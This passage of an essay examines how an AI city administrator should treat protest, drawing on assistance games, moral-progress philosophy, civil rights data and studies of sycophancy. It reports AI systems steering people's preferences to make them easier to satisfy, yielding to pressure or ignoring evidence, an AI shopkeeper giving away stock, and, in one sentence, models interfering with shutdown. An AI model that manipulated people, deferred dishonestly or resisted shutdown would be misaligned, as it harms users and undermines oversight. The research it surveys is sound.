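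The rule discards some information, since a person who writes 28 times probably cares more than one who writes once. But repeat comments take so little effort that the other 27 are weak evidence of how much more that person cares. For the later Ohio project, the developer also removed anonymous comments from its count, after which nearly half of those from nearby towns were favourable. That step is harder to defend, because an anonymous comment may be forged but may also come from a farmer who doesn't want to fall out with the neighbours.

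### Whether organised protest is less genuine

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, uses "astroturfing" to mean recruiting people to send prewritten letters that give a false appearance of grassroots feeling. It distinguishes this from using AI to invent constituents. *When Detection Fails* (2025) adds that the opinion an astroturfing campaign promotes need not be false, because the deception is about the crowd that appears to support it.

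By that standard, organisation alone doesn't make a protest less genuine. Unions, churches and residents' associations all write letters for their members to sign. The Californian consultant defended his campaign as making it easy for people to "voice their concerns directly to board members". That may be a fair description for the two people who confirmed their letters, but it clearly isn't for the three who had never heard of theirs.

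Funding can make a crowd more representative. In the earlier example, the students marched but the hospital patients stayed at home, because marching was a burden of 20 units and each patient had only 15 at stake. If a charity hires a minibus that cuts the patients' burden to 5, they march too, and the administrator learns more from the funded crowd than from the spontaneous one.

Paying the marchers themselves has the opposite effect once the payment exceeds the burden of attending. People with nothing at stake will then come, and the size of the crowd will depend on the sponsor's budget. To distinguish paying for a minibus from paying people to march, an administrator would need to know who funded a protest and what the money bought. The organisers of the broadband campaign concealed this information. The administrator could require campaigns to disclose it, but a shopkeeper who needs a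 licence from the administrator might then be afraid to pay for the patients' minibus.

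## Historical and philosophical evidence that protest changes what people want

In an assistance game, people's preferences exist before the machine starts to learn them and stay the same while it learns. Milli and colleagues explicitly call the numbers that define a person's reward "static". Under this assumption, a march can reveal or misrepresent people's preferences but can't change them. If protest does change what people want, a march changes the preferences that the machine is trying to learn by watching it.

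### Claims that people had not recognised

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the abolition of slavery to explain how a society learns that it has been wrong. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes moral principles as rules that everyone could accept living under, so learning what is right partly means learning what people can accept. American slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping north, and free workers were not streaming south to ask to be enslaved. Anderson treats every act of resistance, even breaking a tool, as a declaration that the slave did not accept the regime.

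Slaves already knew that they wanted freedom, and a machine in an assistance game could have learned this from their escapes if it counted them among its principals. It is harder to represent in such a game how resistance changed the preferences of people who weren't protesting. Anderson argues that powerful people are biased towards rules that suit them, and that debate alone seldom corrects this bias. On this account, they change their minds when resistance disrupts ordinary life and makes it hard to ignore that others reject the rules.

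Anderson's example of the bias is Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher who opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but proposed an emancipation process that would have kept most people born into slavery enslaved for decades. A machine that learned its objective only by asking well-meaning philosophers what they wanted would have learned to end slavery gradually.

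Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, describes moral progress as people changing their practices to overcome the problems they face. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, his main examples are abolition, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks these changes were needlessly slow, sometimes because society ignored complaints, and sometimes because the people it wronged had come to accept its judgements and didn't complain. The second case is a serious problem for an AI administrator, because women who had grown up believing that politics was for men might not march for the vote. The administrator would correctly conclude that they didn't want the vote at the time, and would take their silence as consent.

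In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that people who never hear their own opinion challenged don't really understand it, even when they are right. On this view, preferences that nobody has challenged are a poor guide for a machine, however sincerely people hold them. Mill also wrote of "experiments of living", a phrase that Kitcher (2012) applies to the many ways societies have tried to live together. But Mill defended opinions more strongly than crowds, and would have let the authorities punish someone for telling an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor.

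Abolition may have required less new moral insight than Anderson's account suggests. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with historian Christopher Brown, dates widespread antislavery sentiment to the 1780s or earlier. Brown thinks people commonly found ways to justify slavery because they didn't know how to act on their discomfort. The movement may therefore have given people a way to act on a belief they already held. A machine that watched them buy sugar would have inferred that they didn't mind how it was produced.

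Brown also argues, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that abolition was not inevitable, because no lasting and successful campaign against slavery arose anywhere before the British movement of the 1700s. This is one case, and the movement's worldwide success left little opportunity for a second to arise independently. But if Brown is right, a ruler who had prevented that movement might have delayed abolition for a very long time.

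### Preferences that people conceal

Public opinion can also appear to change when people's private preferences haven't. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A government that seems secure can lose its support after a small event makes the opposition look slightly stronger. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran used the same idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe came as a surprise.

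Suppose ten residents all privately want an AI administrator gone. One will march alone, two will march once two others are marching, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. One person marches and nobody joins. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That resident joins the first marcher, which brings in a third, and so on until all ten are marching, though what they want hasn't changed.

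This account fits assistance games well because people's preferences are fixed but hidden. The administrator's mistake would be to take the one-person protest as a sign of contentment. On Anderson's account, the administrator could have known exactly what everyone wanted before the protest and still been wrong about what they would want afterwards. Anonymous surveys before and after a protest can help distinguish hidden preferences from changed ones, because people who were only hiding their views should give similar answers both times, provided they trust the anonymity.

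### Votes and attitudes after the civil rights protests

Some of the best data on whether protest changes minds come from the American civil rights movement. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied whether Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 were related to the Democratic share of the presidential vote. Wasow mainly compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before an election with other counties. To isolate white voters, Wasow ran the analysis on counties that were at least 90% white.

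Nonviolent protest nearby raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow used rainfall to test whether the violent protests had caused the fall. In April 1968, 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King, nearly all within a week. Based on where it rained that week, Wasow estimated that these protests cut the Democratic share in these mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain before the assassination, or later in April, predicted no such change. In 10,000 simulations of the 1968 election without these protests, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about 75% of the time.

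These results are good evidence that protest changed votes and could turn voters against the protesters' cause, but weaker evidence that it changed values. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. A change that fades so soon looks more like a change in attention than in values. The political scientist Ryan Enos also warns, in an article by Blei, against applying the findings to the present, because racial politics were very different in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive.

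In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Mazumder (2018) looked for lasting change using surveys of more than 150,000 people. White people surveyed between 2006 and 2011 were 2 percentage points more likely to support affirmative action if they lived in a county where the New York Times had reported a civil rights protest between 1960 and 1965. They were also more likely to be Democrats and expressed less racial resentment.

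That difference may have existed without the protests. Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites’ racial attitudes?*, point out that students led much of the movement and that college graduates hold more liberal views on race. When they accounted for college education and several other features of each county, the difference fell from 2 points to 1.1, which could be due to chance. Across three measures of protest and three of attitudes, eight of the nine results were no longer statistically significant.

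Biggs and colleagues don't show that the protests had no lasting effect. Their estimate of the effect stayed positive in all 486 versions of their main analysis. The newspaper also missed many protests, including all of those in 20 of the 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in spring 1960, and such errors tend to make real effects harder to detect. Both analyses compare counties within the same state, so neither could detect a change that television brought to the whole country at once.

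There is also evidence of backlash against peaceful protest. The Poor People's Campaign of 1968 was peaceful and had no detectable effect on congressional elections on average, but in the South it was associated with fewer Democratic votes and lower turnout. Biggs and colleagues also cite studies in which protest polarised opinion or weakened support for democracy. If a march makes residents less sympathetic to the marchers, a machine that accurately tracks what residents want will serve the marchers worse afterwards.

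A defender of fixed preferences could reply that none of these people changed what they fundamentally wanted. A northern voter who saw police attack peaceful marchers on television may have always opposed such violence and only then learned that it was happening. Voting records can't rule this out. But if the reply is right, fixed preferences are harder for a machine to use, because they are much more basic than anything people ask for or vote for, and people may not yet know what they imply.

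### A machine that expects people to change

If preferences change, a machine can never finish learning them, which seems to solve the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an administrator tracks one number, the value residents place on a bus plan. Its uncertainty is a variance, the average squared error it expects, and starts at 6. Each period it gets one reading, such as a march, with a noise variance of 6:

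uncertainty after a reading = (uncertainty before × 6) / (uncertainty before + 6)

If preferences are fixed, the uncertainty falls to 3, then 2, then 1.5, and approaches zero. If they instead drift at random with a variance of 1 per period, the machine has to add 1 to its uncertainty before each new reading, and the uncertainty settles at 2. Each period, drift then raises it to 3, and the next reading brings it back to (3 × 6) / (3 + 6) = 2.

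| Readings so far | Uncertainty if preferences are fixed | Uncertainty if preferences drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

So if preferences drift, another march is always of some use to the machine. If it currently values the plan at zero, the next reading is worth about 0.4 units under drift, compared with 0.02 under fixed preferences after 50 readings. If it values the plan at 2 units, a reading under drift is worth less than 0.01, because it will probably build the routes anyway. But if it then ignored residents for ten periods, its uncertainty would grow to 12, and a reading would again be worth about 0.4 units, even with its estimate still at 2.

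A machine that wrongly assumes preferences are fixed would, after 50 readings, estimate its average squared error at about 0.1, when the true figure would be about 17. It gives a march from the first year as much weight as one from last week, so it ends up serving what residents used to want.

Designers can therefore give a machine a lasting reason to listen by having it expect people's preferences to change. This doesn't guarantee that it will tolerate protest, since it could learn those preferences from surveys. A more basic weakness is that preferences in the model drift on their own, unaffected by protest or by the machine.

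### When the march causes the change

Suppose ninety residents would each gain 1 unit from a bus plan and ten hospital patients would each lose 4 units, for a total of +50. The patients want to march and tell people what the hospital bus means to them. They have a 40% chance of persuading the other ninety, who would then each count the plan as a loss of 1 unit. The total would fall to −130, and the council would cancel the plan.

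A machine that serves residents' present preferences counts cancellation as a loss of 50 units. The march therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, and the machine would accept any smaller loss to stop the patients speaking, unless it expected to learn something useful from them. The calculation is the same as for a machine whose mandate was fixed by a legislature. Being unsure what residents want now wouldn't help much, because the march could change those preferences, whatever they are.

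Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped develop the off-switch game, are co-authors. In the paper's model, a person's "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how the person rates each of the machine's actions, and those actions can change it.

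In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. A machine that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when a person can have either of two sets of preferences, a machine that plans far enough ahead will steer them into the second set if that gives a higher average score in the long run (Theorem 1). An administrator with lasting power would have a long time to benefit from making residents easier to please.

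If the machine instead serves the preferences Bob started with, it never turns him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he was already one at the start, it keeps him that way and pushes him back if he changes his mind. Retraining it on his latest views may not help, since by then he may ask to stay as he is. An administrator that learned its objective from the free citizens of a slave society could preserve slavery in the same way.

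Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The last column of this table applies their analysis to an administrator:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Problem for an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Residents as they were at the start | It entrenches old views |
| Real-time | Residents as they are at each moment | It gains by steering them towards views that are easy to satisfy |
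| Final | Residents as they are at the end | It has even more freedom to steer them |
| Natural shifts | Residents as they would have become without the machine | It ignores what they learn by protesting against its plans |
| Real-time, without influence | Residents at each moment, if the machine leaves their views to develop naturally | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| One step ahead | Residents at the next moment | It can still gain from quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
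| Privileged | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences residents could come to hold | One hostile set can block any plan |

The fourth objective looks promising for a city, because it would let the administrator follow ordinary changes in public opinion without gaining from changes it had caused. But it would leave out much of what a governed population learns from protest. If the administrator had never proposed the bus plan, the patients would never have marched, and the ninety would never have heard from them. The last objective would protect the patients in this example, since the plan scores +50 before the march and −130 after it, but it would also block almost every improvement to the old routes.

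All eight either reward influence that people may not want or make the machine too cautious to be useful. The examples are tiny and invented, so they can't show how often real systems would behave this way. But the machine in them already knows everyone's preferences and how these will change, so more data about residents wouldn't solve the problem.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can reverse our judgement of what the machine should do. Suppose Bob doesn't want to hear from people who have escaped slavery, but hearing one of them would turn him into an abolitionist who wanted to hear more. Few people would object to that change.

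### Standards instead of preferences

If changing preferences can't tell a machine what to do, designers might aim at the reasons behind them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a machine that records only the preferences misses what produced them. A resident may oppose the bus plan because they think nobody should be cut off from a hospital. A machine that recorded only a score of −15 for this plan would lack that reason, which also applies to the next plan and to other people's hospitals.

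Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. One standard for an administrator might be to hear from the people who would lose a service before removing it. The machine would then permit the patients' march whether or not it expected to learn anything, and would not be allowed to prevent it for the sake of present preferences. They also favour many systems with different standards over one powerful system serving everybody's combined preferences, so they might well object to a single administrator for a whole city.

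This seems to me a better basis for protecting protest than a calculation of what each march is worth. But people can be as wrong about standards as about preferences. The free citizens of a slave society would have negotiated standards without the slaves. A city would need a way for people to challenge the standards themselves, including people the original negotiators left out, who would often have to protest to get a hearing.

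### What people would want on reflection

Another reply is that the machine could serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought for longer. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition, which Carroll and colleagues list as a privileged objective. If the ninety residents would side with the patients after reflection, the plan is already worth −130 by this standard, so the machine would drop it before anyone marched and would have no reason to keep the patients quiet.

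But this gives the machine a fixed, hidden target again, so it might finish learning and stop needing protest. It would also have to predict the result of reflection that nobody has done. Anderson is sceptical of philosophers who work out moral truths by imagining how they would decide in invented cases. People often regret decisions they considered carefully with all the facts, and Anderson expects imagined deliberation to be even less reliable. A machine that simulated residents' reflection would rely on imagined deliberation for everything.

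Someone must also decide which changes in what people want are improvements. Suppose a second march persuades the ninety to oppose the new routes because the buses would bring poorer people into their neighbourhood. Both marches changed what residents wanted, and residents may have learned something true from each. To count only the first change as an improvement, the machine needs a standard that doesn't come from residents' preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to several attempts by economists and others to correct preferences, for instance by removing biases or ignoring choices made under addiction.

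Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid begging the question by judging a change by how it came about instead of whether we like the result. A change deserves more trust if it came from reducing bias or from trying out a new arrangement and living with it. Abolition involved both, and people kept learning afterward. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work, and so shaped what others understood freedom to mean. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) considers the stronger idea that using a good method might itself be a form of progress.

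An administrator could apply this kind of test without knowing the right answer about buses. It could give more weight to a change of mind that came from hearing the patients than to one that came from a forged video. The second march would be harder to classify. Its supporters would say they had learned about the plan's effects, while its critics would say the supporters had given in to prejudice. The two sides would be disagreeing about what counts as a bias.

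A city could avoid some of these judgements by restricting the machine instead. Residents could try to change each other's minds by any lawful means, and the machine would have to accept the result without taking part in the argument. This rule would have protected lawful campaigns against slavery, but it would also protect a campaign to turn the city against its poorest residents, and the machine would then have to serve the resulting preferences.

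## Tests of how present AI systems respond to objection

The machines in the proofs give way to a protest only if it changes their estimate of whether a plan is harmful, but today's language models often give way to a user who offers no evidence. Researchers call this sycophancy. To test for it, they let a model answer a question, have a user object, and record whether the model abandons a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in an early version of the test, simply asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models.

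### Yielding without learning

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3 8B abandoned only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

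All four models corrected fewer errors when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. Qwen3's correction rate fell to 40%. An AI administrator that behaved this way would give less weight to a resident's accurate account of a missed bus connection than to the same words in an official document.

A user's opinion may be evidence about the right answer, so changing an answer in response can be rational. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by stating how reliable the objector was. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then told it that another, fictitious model had answered differently and was right a certain percentage of the time.

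When Gemma's first answer to a two-way choice was hidden from it and its confidence had been below about 77%, it usually switched to the answer of an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma usually switched if its confidence had been below 96%. Under Bayes' rule, a model that began 96% sure should still have been 91% sure after that adviser disagreed. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

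Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when its first answer was visible and 85% of the time when it was hidden. An AI administrator that behaved this way might respond differently to the same march depending on whether its original plan was still in the text it was reading.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that language-model agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. A governing AI that did the same would defer to a protest without learning from it.

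### Newer models and different objections

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. Each model judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly, and a user then objected. To isolate the effect of the objection, the researchers repeated each conversation without it. The table gives the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points:

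| Model | User asserts the opposite view | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not yield to either kind of objection. Across the models, yielding to one kind did almost nothing to predict yielding to the other. Suppose one march demands that the hospital bus stay and another asks for a review. Two AI administrators could disagree about which march to heed, even if both marches had the same cause and the same number of people.

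Asserting the opposite view moved Sonnet 5's verdicts most, by about 92 points, on the ten stories it had judged least consistently. An uncertain machine should behave roughly this way, since new evidence matters most when a decision is close. But the same assertion also moved its verdicts by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times.

Moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Counting changed answers would not reveal this difference between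 the models. Recalculation also mainly corrects mistakes about means, not ends.

### Thinking again

An objection can improve a model's answers even if the objector doesn't know whether they are right. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a user responded to every multiple-choice answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. When it had room for a full reply to the objection, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, or a few sentences, the objection hardly changed accuracy.

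The effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × abandonment rate)

At Qwen3-4B's rates, objecting helps only if the model is initially right less than 76% of the time. If the same rates applied to bus plans, objecting to every plan would raise the share of right decisions by 3.4 percentage points for a planner that was initially right 70% of the time, but lower it by 7.9 percentage points for one that was initially right 90% of the time.

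Lee's models were small, and larger ones may have very different rates. But an objection to every answer can't show which answers are wrong, so the improvement came from the model's second attempt. A city could get the same benefit without allowing protest, by making its administrator review every plan.

### Loud minorities and quiet ones

These tests involve one user, but an AI governing a city would face objections from many people. Suppose it reconsiders a sound plan after every objection and has a 13.6% chance of dropping it each time. If the chances are independent, it has a 77% chance of dropping the plan by the tenth objection. That figure would be the same whether ten residents objected once each or one resident objected ten times, even if thousands of others silently supported the plan.

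Real objections probably wouldn't affect a model independently of one another, and a crowd may change a model's language more than its conclusions. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) put minorities with a fixed opinion among otherwise neutral language-model agents. The neutral agents' arguments came to resemble the minority's closely even when their numerical opinions moved only moderately. A governing AI that repeated protesters' language might therefore seem more persuaded than it was.

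Models may instead overlook a minority that doesn't dominate the conversation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. On tariff policy, the summaries represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than they represented others, apparently because there were few of them. An administrator with both weaknesses could give way to one persistent person in a chat and overlook ten hospital patients in a large set of comments.

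### Where the yielding comes from

Sycophancy can look like the humility of a machine that is unsure of its objective, but it may have other causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a widely held view that models learn sycophancy from training on human approval, because people approve of agreement. It also cites evidence that an internal direction linked to sycophancy appears while a model is still learning to predict text. Neither account involves uncertainty about what people want. *AssistanceZero*, the project that scaled up assistance games, points out that training on human ratings does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals.

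Developers can train models to yield less to pressure, but this can also make them less responsive to evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing evidence fell by about 50 points. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence mostly avoided this loss, although the two skills still conflicted on some tasks, and the conflict was worse for Qwen3. An AI administrator trained to resist angry crowds might therefore also ignore a resident who brings a timetable as evidence.

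### A shopkeeper told to make a profit

A machine with a fixed objective should resist requests that harm the objective and accept information that serves it. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI shopkeeper did nearly the reverse. The company had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, named Claudius for the experiment, run a small shop in its office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions: "Your task is to generate profits from it".

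Customers talked Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. *Project Vend* reports that staff goaded it into selling at a substantial loss. But when a customer pointed out that Claudius was charging $3 for a drink that was free in a neighboring fridge, it didn't change course. An employee also questioned its staff discount, since 99% of customers were staff. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" Anthropic cites this exchange as an example of its failure to learn reliably from mistakes.

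So a written mandate doesn't guarantee that a language model will behave like the fixed-objective machine in the theory. The shop is weak evidence about government, because its customers were partly playing a game and its model is now old. In a second phase, Anthropic added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. But when journalists tried a version in their newsroom, it gave away nearly all its stock within days, one of them wrote in To Vima.

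Models can also hold too firmly to a task, and in some tests they have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### An assistant that learns from corrections

*AssistanceZero* is a much closer test of the theory, because its assistant was built to be uncertain about a person's goal. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, then plans its own actions. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, so the assistant can't consider them one by one.

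In one case the assistant built the walls too tall. The person objected by breaking one block, and the assistant inferred the correct height and removed the other extra blocks itself. Sixteen people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used in training. They did worst with simulated people who were rational or noisily rational, as much of the theory assumes, and best with simulated people who planned ahead but also imitated the recorded behaviour of five real players. An administrator would need similar data about protesters, which would be much harder to collect.

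The researchers also tried a simpler training method, which rewarded an assistant only for its own correct actions. They warned that the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could act instead. An administrator that got credit only for improvements it made itself could have a similar reason to obstruct residents' own projects.

Breaking a block is a much clearer objection than a march. It shows exactly what is wrong, it comes from the only person whose goal counts, and nobody has a reason to fake it. The house can also be rebuilt in minutes.

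### When people want a machine to refuse

People sometimes prefer a machine that refuses an order. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people to read ten short scenarios in which someone gave a robot a risky order, such as carrying an overloaded crate. The robot complied, refused with a statement of concern, or refused and offered a safer alternative. Participants rated its reply for appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy, blame and risk. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with a statement of concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative.

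The participants were mostly young and based in Ukraine. Every order was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people would react if they thought the robot was wrong, as residents marching against an administrator would. The study also didn't include a blunt refusal for comparison, so it can't show how much the polite wording added.

Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to help build a simulation for training robots to refuse. When the simulated users were unfamiliar and the signals of risk were misleading, an ordinary trained robot refused about twice as often per session, but the share of risky orders that it obeyed and that caused harm rose from 1.7% to 9.9%. Robots that could neither ask for clarification nor propose an alternative were much worse at deciding which orders to refuse.

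### Simulated governments

Few experiments put a language model in charge of a community and record how it responds to complaints, and none seems to have measured its response to protest. *SimCity* (2025) comes fairly close. In it, a language model governs a simulated city to improve the overall standard of living, and its instructions include a section for citizen feedback alongside city statistics and possible projects. Researchers could remove that section and see which decisions change.

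*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes an earlier system in which simulated residents evaluated plans and a planning agent revised the plans based on their evaluations. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a language model divides budgets from real participatory-budgeting cases, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. These systems collect residents' views by consulting them, so they don't test whether the planner would take into account the views of people it hadn't consulted.

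A better-known experiment, Emergence World, gave different models control of simulated towns of ten AI agents for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all ten alive with no recorded crimes, according to Gizmodo. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Grok's town had 180 crimes and died out within four days. Crime and survival are weak evidence of how a town treats dissent, since a town could have no crime because its residents were content or because they never objected to anything.

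Simulated residents may also protest about different things than real residents do. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that such simulations can misrepresent the people they model and argues that researchers should not simulate a population without its participation.

Even models that do not govern can affect protest by helping people organise or refusing to. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests this with matched requests for help with a peaceful, lawful petition. The requests vary in whether the petition opposes or supports a government policy, and whether it names the Chinese government or no country. A similar test could show whether an AI administrator would help its critics as readily as its supporters.

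Researchers could also test the bus example. They could give a model the original figures, show it a large protest, and see whether its estimate of harm rises from 30% to 72%. If they instead told the model that sound plans draw protests as often as harmful ones, its estimate should stay at 30%, however angry the crowd. They could also let the model decide whether to permit the next march, and see whether it bans marches that can't change its estimate.
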